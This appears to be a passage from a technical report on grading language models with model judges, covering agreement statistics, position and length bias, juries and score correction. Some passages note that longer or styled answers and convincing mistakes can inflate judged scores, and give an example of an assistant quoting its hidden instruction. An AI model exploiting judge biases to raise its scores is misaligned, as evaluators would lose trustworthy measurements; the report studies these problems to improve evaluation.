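The automated grader's agreement with the professionals was 65.7%, and the professionals' agreement with each other was 70.8%. A grader that picked winners by tossing a coin would get 50% on this measure, so the automated grader achieved only about three-quarters of the professionals' agreement above chance. It also agreed less with the professionals on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues don't regard it as a full substitute for expert graders.

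The models in those tests are now well out of date, and newer expert-graded results are scarce. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA on the 220 public tasks, but a panel of models judges the work and the result is an Elo rating, which doesn't show how often a professional would prefer the model's work to a colleague's.

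OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that larger gains on GDPval were associated with faster growth in businesses' use of the company's most capable models. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). This is weak support for the benchmark's validity, because the correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation between departments and could easily arise by chance in so small a sample. People may also use a model more because of its price or because their employer encourages them to.

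### Adjusting for length and style

Readers often prefer longer answers with headings, bold type and bullet points, and model judges tend to as well. A developer could therefore raise a model's rating by making it write more, even if its answers were no more accurate or useful. Arena offers ratings with "style control" to deal with this, and a version of AlpacaEval controls for length. Both add a style term to the statistical model. In simplified form,

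$$\ln \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \beta_i - \beta_j + \gamma\, d_{ij},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the difference in style between the two responses, such as their difference in length, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly that difference affects the votes. Without the last term, this is the Bradley-Terry formula in another form. A program estimates $\gamma$ and the strengths together and then ranks the models by strength alone. The adjusted ranking is an estimate of which model would win if both wrote in the same style.

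Suppose A is 100 points above B before the adjustment, and the program attributes 60 of those points to A's longer answers. The adjusted gap is 40 points, and A's expected win rate falls from 64% to 56%. The program can separate the effect of length from the effect of content only because a model's answers vary in length from one prompt to the next. If every model wrote in its own fixed style, we couldn't tell from the votes whether people liked the style or the content.

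The adjusted rating is not necessarily fairer. A longer answer about a baby's fever may be better because it lists the warning signs, and adjusting for length can remove some of the credit for that. The adjustment also leaves out anything that nobody has measured. Arena adjusts for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text, but flattery and false confidence can also win votes and are much harder to count.

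In professional work, presentation is often part of the task. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, the black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt also asked for checks of correctness, so better formatting may not account for the whole gain. But a client would care about both improvements, and a style adjustment that removed the benefit of legible slides would make GDPval less realistic.

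Length can affect rubric scores too, because a longer response has more chances to meet each criterion, especially if no criterion penalises padding. Artificial Analysis reports length-adjusted scores for HealthBench and for HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks.

### What rubrics omit and what preferences reward

A rubric gives credit only for what its author thought of. The rubric for the feverish baby has no criterion for tone, so a reply that frightened the parent unnecessarily could still get full marks. Rubrics can also penalise responses that are better than the author expected. If a client's question rests on a mistake, a response that points this out may fail most of the criteria, because the author wrote them for an answer to the original question. The author can add criteria after seeing some responses, but then has to mark the earlier ones again to keep the scores comparable.

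The main argument for pairwise comparison is that graders can consider anything they notice, without anyone having to define the criteria in advance. GDPval's graders, for example, often considered structure, style and relevance as well as correctness. Lambert similarly says that AI companies still use human votes and Elo ratings internally for what other benchmarks can't measure.

People notice some qualities more easily than others. A grader can see a misaligned table at once but might need an hour to find a wrong number in it. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall result and did particularly well on appearance, while GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy. GPT-5's losses were mainly due to formatting. The graders were experienced professionals with plenty of time, so their preferences can't be dismissed as superficial. But a buyer who cares mainly about correct calculations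 might rank the models differently.

Rubrics have an advantage here because they can direct the grader to the number in the table. Their marks also show which requirements a response missed, although not why it missed them. Patwardhan and colleagues instead had to group the graders' written explanations to find out why models lost, and they left some unlabelled because the reason was unclear.

A rubric can also show that every response is bad. If two replies about the baby both fail to recommend urgent care, both lose the same ten points under the rubric. A pairwise comparison still produces a winner unless the grader declares a tie, and that reply may win only because it is kinder. Pairwise comparison works better when all the responses are good, because a grader can still prefer one when several models meet every criterion in a rubric. Patwardhan and colleagues count this as an advantage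 of GDPval, since they could keep measuring progress by replacing the human opponent with increasingly strong models.

Rubrics and pairwise comparisons also require expert work at different times. Experts spend many hours on a rubric before anyone tests a model, as they did for CL-bench and ExpertLongBench, but a model can then grade each new response with little further work. GDPval's professionals had to make new comparisons for every model. They made nine for each of the 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, at an average of more than an hour each. Using model judges removes most of that work, but the ratings then reflect the models' preferences instead of the professionals'.

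AA-Briefcase uses both procedures. Its rubric covers requirements that a judge can mark as met or unmet from a single submission. Judges compare two submissions for the same task on analytical quality and presentation, which are harder to define. Artificial Analysis converts the rubric results into simulated matches to combine them with the analytical quality and presentation comparisons in one rating. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GDPval-AA, which uses only pairwise comparison, from its main index of model capability and kept AA-Briefcase at 15% of the total.

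## How well judges agree with people, with each other and with themselves

Model judges mark the criteria in CL-bench and compare the submissions in AA-Briefcase, so the scores depend on the quality of the judges' verdicts. Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, with another judge's, or with its own on a second run. A judge can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

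### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance, with the same formula as the Scott's $\pi$ that Chandak and colleagues used:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each grader kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Like $\pi$, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, but its chance level is calculated from each grader's own mix instead of the average of the two.

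Suppose a judge and a person compare 100 pairs of responses, labelled A and B. Each chooses A 50 times and B 50 times, and they agree on 85 pairs. Then $p_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.70.$$

The same 85% agreement is much weaker evidence if one verdict is much more common than the other. If both graders passed 90% of the responses, chance agreement $p_e$ would be $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ and kappa only 0.17.

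### The gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench records which of two chat responses people preferred, JudgeBench records which response is objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a chosen response with a rejected one.

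Norman and colleagues' main finding is that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason for the gap, can't explain all of it. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (A, B or a tie), and they put chance agreement at about one third. At that rate, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78 rather than 0.511.

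Ties probably account for the rest, because the agreement figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to cover all three verdicts.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MT-Bench, reports agreement both with and without ties, so a rough check is possible. The first two rows of the table give the paper's figures for the first question in each conversation. The last row applies the kappa formula to the second row, with chance agreement set at one third.

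| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, ties left out | 85% | 81% |
| Agreement, ties counted | 66% | 63% |
| Estimated kappa, ties counted | 0.49 | 0.45 |

For GPT-4, counting ties lowers the figure by 19 points, and correcting for chance lowers it by another 17. The result is close to the kappas Norman and colleagues report, so roughly half of their gap seems to come from ties. This estimate is approximate because they tested newer judges and handled ties slightly differently.

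Ties matter this much partly because judges rarely call them. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie in only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons. When a judge calls so few ties, almost every comparison that a person considers a tie counts as a disagreement.

On RewardBench, which has no ties, chance correction does explain the gap between raw agreement and kappa. With two evenly split labels, kappa equals $2p_o - 1$, where $p_o$ is the raw agreement rate. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the labels 94.3% of the time, which gives an expected kappa of 0.886. Its reported kappa was 0.879.

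Norman and colleagues are right to recommend publishing kappa, but a kappa near 0.5 on MT-Bench is less alarming than it looks, because two people would score about 0.45 with each other. Agreement also depends on how different the responses are. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A judge tested mainly on unequal pairs may therefore do much worse at separating closely matched leading models.

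### Order, length and layout

A judge has position bias if it tends to prefer the response in a particular position, usually the first. To measure this, researchers show the judge each pair in both orders. Norman and colleagues calculate

$$|P(\text{first response wins}) - 0.5|,$$

which is zero for a judge that favours neither position. On MT-Bench, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as the least biased judge, scored 0.125.

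An average position-bias score can hide reversals in opposite directions because they cancel out. Kimi K2.5 scored only 0.004 but changed its verdict on 9.5% of comparisons when the order changed. The highest score, 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, is also hard to interpret. The model reversed 18.9% of its verdicts. A consistent verdict gives each position one win, and a reversal gives one position both wins, so these reversals could produce a bias of at most about 0.095. The reported score probably includes something else, perhaps ties. The share of verdicts that change is easier to interpret.

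*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) reports the same problem in other judges. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers changed. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge tested, changed 32%. More accurate judges changed fewer verdicts, but every judge changed some.

A common remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the judge prefers the same response both times. This doubles the number of judgements, and verdicts that change with the order become ties. Evaluators can instead randomise the order, which removes the bias from an average over many comparisons but leaves individual verdicts unreliable.

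A judge can give consistent verdicts that depend partly on the order of the answers, so running it again in the same order won't reveal the bias. Norman and colleagues had judges grade the same comparisons three to five times and measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but handles more than two sets of grades. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, at 0.992, but also the most biased. On the harder JudgeBench, its repeatability was still 0.979, but it changed 36.7% of its verdicts when the order changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similarly repeatable and biased.

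Evidence is mixed on whether judges favor longer answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges they tested. They conclude that length bias has become much less of a practical concern, at least with the one prompt they used.

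Padding answers tests for length bias more directly than a correlation with length does, because longer answers may also differ in quality. When Yang and colleagues added harmless filler to responses, their measure of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. So current judges may have little general preference for length but still sometimes reward padding.

A response's layout can also affect its grade. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, changed only the blank lines, spaces or indentation in responses and checked whether four judges still gave the expected grade. On two of the three benchmarks with these layout tests, the judges' average accuracy was lowest on a layout test, below their accuracy on paraphrased responses. The judges were also less stable when grading student essays from 1 to 6 than when giving yes-or-no verdicts.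 No judge was reliable on everything, but most tests used only ten responses, so the exact rates are uncertain.

All of these tests use more or less honest responses, and people can also induce judges to pass worthless answers.

### When people disagree too

It makes little sense to expect a judge to agree with people more than people agree with each other. In the MT-Bench figures above, when ties were counted, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. Without ties, its agreement with people was 85%, against 81% between people. Zheng and colleagues counted a verdict as a tie if GPT-4 changed it when the order of the answers changed, so the 85% leaves out many of the comparisons on which GPT-4 was least reliable.

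A single person's vote isn't a perfect standard either. When someone's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgment. People considered it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

The way researchers combine people's grades can also make a judge look better than a person. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined three sets of human grades for code and for short texts about code. In one set, six people rated how well 400 commit messages (programmers' notes about a change) explained the reason for the change. GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.69 among the six people.

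That comparison favors GPT-4, because a median smooths out individual quirks and so is easier to agree with than another person's rating. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, agreement rose to 0.78 and GPT-4's lead disappeared.

They found a second problem with disputed cases. Selecting cases on which certain raters disagree makes those raters look bad, but it doesn't affect an outsider in the same way. On the summaries of code that people disagreed about most, GPT-4 Turbo seemed far better than a person at judging whether the content was adequate. When the researchers put a person in the judge's place and used the other raters' disagreement to pick the summaries, that person showed a similar lead.

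On all three sets, the best judges from the original studies scored below the fairer human baseline, although the difference was not significant for code readability. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better. However, He and colleagues reused the original studies' prompts, and the newer models might do better with prompts written for them.

In some fields, people disagree so much that a judge can make large errors and still grade like one of them. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) had three people independently grade each of 45 solutions to German law cases, using a detailed rubric. On a 100-point scale, the highest and lowest marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average. A solution needs 50 points to pass, so the choice of grader could easily decide whether it passed.

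Nagl and colleagues cite a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams. The marks for each exam spanned an average of 6.47 points on the German scale from 0 to 18, and only 42% of the marks were within one point of the exam's average.

The main judge for the German benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini, was given the rubric and a reference solution. Its marks correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.76 and differed from it by 10.8 points on average. Agreement on whether a solution should pass had a kappa of 0.60. These errors would be serious for an exact-match checker, but they are within the range of disagreement among the reviewers.

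A stricter test is whether the judge could replace a reviewer. The judge succeeds against one of the five reviewers if it agrees with the other four at least as well as that reviewer does, and it passes the test if it succeeds against at least half of the five. On solutions written by people, some with AI help, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed, each succeeding against three reviewers. Four other judges failed. The result is very uncertain because there were so few reviewers, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's success rate is 15% to 95%.

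On solutions written by models, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell to zero, and the other judges' rates fell too. Models wrote only 15 of the 45 solutions, so this result is also uncertain. But benchmarks are used to grade models' answers, so it is not enough to show that a judge can grade people's answers.

### What changes with the judge

Yang and colleagues kept the responses fixed and changed only the judge. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B raised the judge's accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, accuracy was 77.9% with the 1.7B judge and 76.9% with the 32B judge. Only two of their 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions of a judge showed a statistically significant difference, and no judge was best on every dataset. If a model's score rises after a benchmark changes its judge, the increase may be due to the new judge.

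A judge's rank also depends on the benchmark. In the experiments by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 moved from seventeenth to fifth. Eleven judges shifted by at least four places across the three benchmarks. Some of this is noise, because kappas on MT-Bench ranged only from 0.376 to 0.511, so tiny differences could change the order. On JudgeBench, they ranged from 0.271 to 0.875. The benchmarks also test different skills, and a judge that can predict which chat response people will like may be unable to tell which of two solutions is correct.

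Two graders can rank models in nearly the same order and still give them different scores. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 236 questions about language and literature. Experts and a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, marked the responses against the question writers' ideal answers. The models' average scores from the experts and from Sol correlated at 0.979, and 13 of the 17 models had the same rank in both. But the experts' scores averaged 39.7% overall, while Sol's averaged 33.4%.

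A judge that is equally harsh on every model won't change how the models rank, but the lower scores would matter to someone deciding whether any of them is good enough to use.

The experts marked responses to the original questions, while Sol marked responses to reworded versions, so some of the gap may come from the responses rather than the marking. This also means the study can't show how often Sol and an expert would give the same response the same mark. Their scores on individual questions correlated at only 0.619, and averaging over more than 200 questions hides much of this variation.

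A second judge, Qwen3 14B, marked the same 36,227 responses as Sol. On a scale from 0 to 2, the two gave identical marks to 66.5% of them. Their weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.582. Qwen's overall average of 41.5% was closer to the experts' average than Sol's was, but its ranking was worse: it placed GPT-OSS 120B second, while Sol and the experts both placed that model eleventh.

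In one question, Jane asks Rob where he got a gardener's number, and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke is that "number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing, such as Rob's bright blue shirt. GPT-OSS 120B invented a vinyl record and a track number to explain the joke. Qwen gave this explanation full marks despite having the ideal answer for comparison, while Sol gave it zero.

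Judges can disagree even more when the texts differ in subtler ways. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score 1,946 earnings-call transcripts on 13 measures, using identical prompts. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.23 for the share of specific words, such as names and dates, even though the prompt defined what to count. Averaging the seven models' scores gave dependable rankings on ten of the 13 measures but dependable score levels on only five. The study suggests that judges may apply even a precise instruction differently, though earnings calls are not benchmark responses and the study doesn't establish which model was right.

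### Checking one criterion at a time

Rubrics are supposed to make grading easier by replacing a general impression with small decisions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 2,458 such decisions, each about whether a research report or a record of a coding agent's work met one criterion. Two groups of people labelled every case, agreeing on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.808), and then settled their disagreements.

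The researchers scored judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that the judge passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. A judge that passed everything would score 50%.

| | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 94.7% | GPT-5.4: 89.4% |
| People, measured against the final labels | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges were about as accurate as people on these tasks. However, Peng and colleagues had removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to check. Judges will probably do worse on real rubrics, which contain some criteria like these.

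Coding records are harder to judge partly because they are about seven times as long as the reports, and the relevant evidence can be spread over many steps. The judges' two main mistakes were passing responses that met only part of a criterion and adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one simplified example, the criterion said that an assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to paste a secret key but quoted the hidden rule as its reason. The judge passed the response because it kept the key secret.

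Judges' accuracy also depended on the prompt and on how many criteria they checked at once. On a sample of the coding records, a prompt that demanded strict and complete satisfaction of the criteria raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Checking several criteria at once costs less, but every judge tested lost accuracy on the coding records when it checked four or five together, often by more than ten points. On the research reports, the effect of checking criteria together was small and mixed.

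### Why juries add less than expected

Some benchmarks use a jury, which combines several verdicts, usually by majority vote. Suppose each of five judges is right 80% of the time. The majority will be right 94% of the time if the judges make their mistakes independently, but only 80% of the time if they all make the same mistakes.

Yang and colleagues model the cases in between. Let $p$ be the accuracy of one vote and $\rho$ the correlation between the votes' errors. For each case, the model draws the probability $q$ of a correct vote from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1:

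$$q \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

When $\rho$ is high, $q$ is usually close to 0 or 1, so the jurors tend to be right or wrong together. With $p = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.7$, a jury of five is right about 81% of the time, barely better than a single judge's 80%.

A correlation of 0.7 is realistic. Repeated votes from one MiniMax model on LLMBar had a $\rho$ between 0.66 and 0.71. For Qwen3 models it was between 0.94 and 0.97. The formula predicted the juries' accuracy to within two points, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by about eight points on LLMBar. A jury of five votes from Qwen3-1.7B was right 48.2% of the time, against 46.3% for one vote. Because a single vote was wrong more often than right, a jury of independent copies would have done worse than one copy.

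Repeated votes can still remove some random variation. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes and that the benefit was larger on coding records. The remaining errors were mostly ones the judge made consistently.

Using different models seems more promising. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. But if overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent errors would overlap by about 4% and 7%. Yang and colleagues likewise found that mixed juries did worse than they would have if their judges' errors were independent. A mixed jury can help, but its three judges provide less evidence than three independent judges would.

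### Reproducing a judged score

Unlike an exact-match checker, a judge may give the same response different marks, even when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. At that temperature, Norman and colleagues measured an average repeatability of 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench. They also cite studies in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at a temperature of zero but as few as 70% at a temperature of one.

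Companies can also update a hosted model without changing its name, and they eventually retire old models. Once a judge is retired, nobody can use it to grade a new model, and another judge's scores aren't directly comparable. Nagl and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.4-mini during their project, and because they had kept every answer, they could re-score them all with the new judge. Their broad conclusions about the different classes of model stayed the same.

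An open-weight judge, whose files anyone can download and store, avoids this problem and can be nearly as accurate. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 92.2% on research reports, 2.5 points below the best judge, and 84.3% on coding records, 5.1 points below the best.

The software that reads the judge's verdict can introduce errors. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, which raised accuracy by as much as 31.7 points when a weak judge debated a strong one. But the software recorded a vote for A whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, and it didn't record how often this happened, so some of the apparent benefit may have come from later rounds replacing these default votes. In early tests by Dev and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning often contradicted the score it gave, so they used another model for that benchmark.

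Norman et al. and Yang et al. both propose rules for reporting judged results. The table combines their main recommendations with details that mattered in the other experiments.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The judge's exact version and the date of the run | The company may change or retire the model |
| The full prompt, the rubric and the number of criteria per call | Each can change accuracy by several points |
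| Temperature, reasoning settings and number of runs | Verdicts can vary between runs |
| The order of the responses and the share of verdicts that change when it is reversed | A repeatable judge may still have position bias |
| How ties count, and how many cases the score leaves out | Agreement can look much higher without ties |
| How many verdicts the software couldn't read, and what it recorded instead | Default verdicts can raise or lower a score |
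| For a jury, the number of votes and the correlation between their errors | Extra votes may add almost nothing |
| Agreement with people on similar responses, and people's agreement with each other | Neither figure means much without the other |

As with exact match, evaluators should publish the responses where they can, along with the judge's raw output. If people have graded some of the responses, other researchers can estimate how much the judge's errors changed the score.

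## How grading errors change scores and rankings

Two rates determine how far a grader's mistakes move a score. The false acceptance rate $a$ is the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, and the false rejection rate $r$ is the share of right answers that it fails. If a model gets a share $\theta$ of the questions right, its observed score $p$ consists of the right answers that pass and the wrong answers that pass by mistake:

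$$p = (1-r)\,\theta + a\,(1-\theta) = a + (1-a-r)\,\theta.$$

The observed score is a linear function of true accuracy. It runs from $a$ for a model that got everything wrong to $1-r$ for one that got everything right, so each extra point of true accuracy adds $1-a-r$ points to the observed score. Statisticians call this slope Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often.

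The MATH-500 experiment by Cai and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi cite, tested a rule-based checker and a language model as verifiers. The checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The survey doesn't report whether the model saw the reference answer. Graders usually do much better with one, so these figures shouldn't be taken as typical of model graders. The formula converts both graders' error rates into scores as follows.

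| True score | Score from the rule-based checker | Score from the model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 71.7% | 73.8% |
| Gap: 20 points | 18 points | 10 points |

The model verifier raises the weaker model's score and lowers the stronger one's. Its two kinds of error cancel at a true score of $a/(a+r)$, or 67.5%. No model can score above 83.8% on average under this verifier, so a model that solved every problem would appear to have plateaued well below 100%.

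Asking more questions doesn't correct the score, because the grading error is systematic. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge with $a = 30\%$ and $r = 10\%$ marking 1,000 responses. The usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of true accuracy where the errors nearly cancelled.

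### Correcting a score, and what it costs

If we know both error rates, we can solve the formula for the true score:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p-a}{1-a-r}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for judged benchmarks. It corrects the model verifier's 63.7% back to 60%.

But dividing by $J$ magnifies random error along with the signal. With 500 questions, the standard error of an observed 63.7% is

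$$\sqrt{\frac{0.637 \times 0.363}{500}} = 2.15 \text{ points}.$$

Here $J$ is 0.502, so the corrected score has a standard error of $2.15/0.502$, or about 4.3 points. A 95% interval would run from roughly 52% to 68%.

Even that assumes we know $a$ and $r$ exactly. In practice, people have to grade some responses to estimate them. If they grade $m_1$ right and $m_0$ wrong responses, and the judge marks $n$ others, the variance that Lee and colleagues derive is

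$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{m_1}\right].$$

Suppose people grade 200 extra responses and find 120 right and 80 wrong. The standard error of the corrected score rises to 7.2 points. If they ignored the judge and reported that 120 of the 200 responses were right, the standard error would be only 3.5 points. The correction uses their grades only to estimate how accurate the judge is, and discards the direct evidence those grades provide about the model.

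Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is accurate enough to make this worthwhile. If its two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15%, even with unlimited judged responses. The true score also can't be too close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges they tested against people's votes on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the task was easier.

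The same approach works for rating scales, with a table of probabilities in place of $a$ and $r$. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided the extremes of a six-grade scale. It gave "weak accept" to about 312 of 1,000 items when the true number was 250. The correction reduced this to about 265, but the standard error grew from 2.4 items to 11.8.

### When rankings reverse

If every model faces the same error rates and $J$ is positive, the better model still has the higher expected score. But the gap between the models' expected scores shrinks, which makes it harder to distinguish from random variation.

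Rankings can reverse when the rates differ between models. Suppose model A gets 70% of the questions right and model B gets 72%. The checker accepts no wrong answers, but it rejects 2% of A's right answers and 8% of B's:

$$0.98 \times 70\% = 68.6\%, \qquad 0.92 \times 72\% = 66.2\%.$$

B is actually two points better than A, but grading errors make it score 2.4 points lower. With a true gap this small, A scores higher whenever B's false rejection rate exceeds 4.7%.

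Format can easily cause differences of this size. Xin found a checker setting that rejected answers ending in a full stop, which would penalise only the models that write one. When judges grade the answers, a padded or confident style can have a similar effect.

Grading errors also depend on how strong the graded model is. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected more right answers from stronger models. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers but 83% of a strong model's, presumably because the strong model's mistakes were more convincing. If such a judge never rejected a right answer, a strong model with a true score of 80% would be observed at 96.6%. Correcting that score with the weak model's error rates would give 95%, which is still 15 points too high.

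Error rates can also vary with the difficulty of the questions. The same judge rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. Error rates measured on an easy benchmark may therefore be useless on a hard one, even for the same model.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal with real responses. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, answered the multiple-choice biology questions in MMLU-Pro, so their true scores were available for comparison. The table shows the results with Mistral Large as the judge. Fiedler estimated the error rates on a third of the questions and the scores on the rest, so the formula only roughly reproduces the observed scores.

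| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Right answers rejected | 25.4% | 1.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| Observed score | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Score corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |

Gemma was 4.8 points better, but one judge's grades made it appear 12.7 points worse. Grades from a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, put it 11.5 points behind. The 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in both cases, so the wrong ranking appeared statistically significant.

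In an unusual setup, these judges saw the question and the model's reasoning, but not the final answer letter, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Some of the "false rejections" may therefore have been fair verdicts on poor reasoning that happened to end in the right letter. A judge that sees the final answer should grade more accurately, so this case is better evidence of how a reversal happens than of how often to expect one.

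The last row of the table shows that correcting one model's score with another model's error rates can make the score less accurate, even though it would save a benchmark maker from grading each new model's responses by hand. Applying the same correction to two scores divides the gap between them by the same $J$, so it can never change their order. Qwen's $J$ was 0.38, so the false 12.7-point gap grew to 33 points, and Gemma's corrected score was much further from the truth than its raw one.

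Using each model's own error rates removed most of the bias, but the resulting estimate was too imprecise to use. For Gemma, $J$ was only 0.09. The interval for the gap ran from Qwen leading by 64 points to Gemma leading by 53.

Fiedler recommends publishing $J$ for each model and the difference between them. A large difference is a clear warning, as it was in biology, but the comparison can still be misleading when the difference is small. In mathematics, the two models were only 0.3 points apart and their $J$ values didn't differ significantly, yet both judges scored Gemma significantly lower. Applying Qwen's rates to Gemma made the false gap larger.

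### Combining human grades with judged responses

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of people's grades. It starts with the average human grade on a small sample and uses the judge only to adjust it. In the notation used here, the formula given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) becomes

$$\hat\theta = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar g_{\text{rest}} - \bar g_{\text{sample}}),$$

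where $\bar h$ is the average human grade on the sample, $\bar g_{\text{sample}}$ is the judge's average on the same responses, and $\bar g_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on the others. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the judge counts.

Suppose human graders pass 61% of 200 responses, and the judge passes 65% of the same responses and 63.7% of another 500. The 200 were probably slightly easier than the other 500, since the judge passed more of them. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $61 + (63.7 - 65) = 59.7\%$. If the judge's pass rate is too high by the same amount on both sets, the error cancels. The method is therefore unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, however biased the judge is, provided that the hand-graded responses are a random sample.

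The basic method sets $\lambda$ to 1, and a refinement called PPI++ chooses the value that minimizes the variance. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared both with the inverted formula and proved that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples. Their variance formulas give the following results for the MATH-500 verifier with a true score of 60%, 500 judged responses and 200 graded by people.

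| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Inverted formula | 7.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, $\lambda = 1$ | 4.0 points |
| Human grades alone | 3.5 points |
| PPI++, $\lambda = 0.37$ | 3.1 points |

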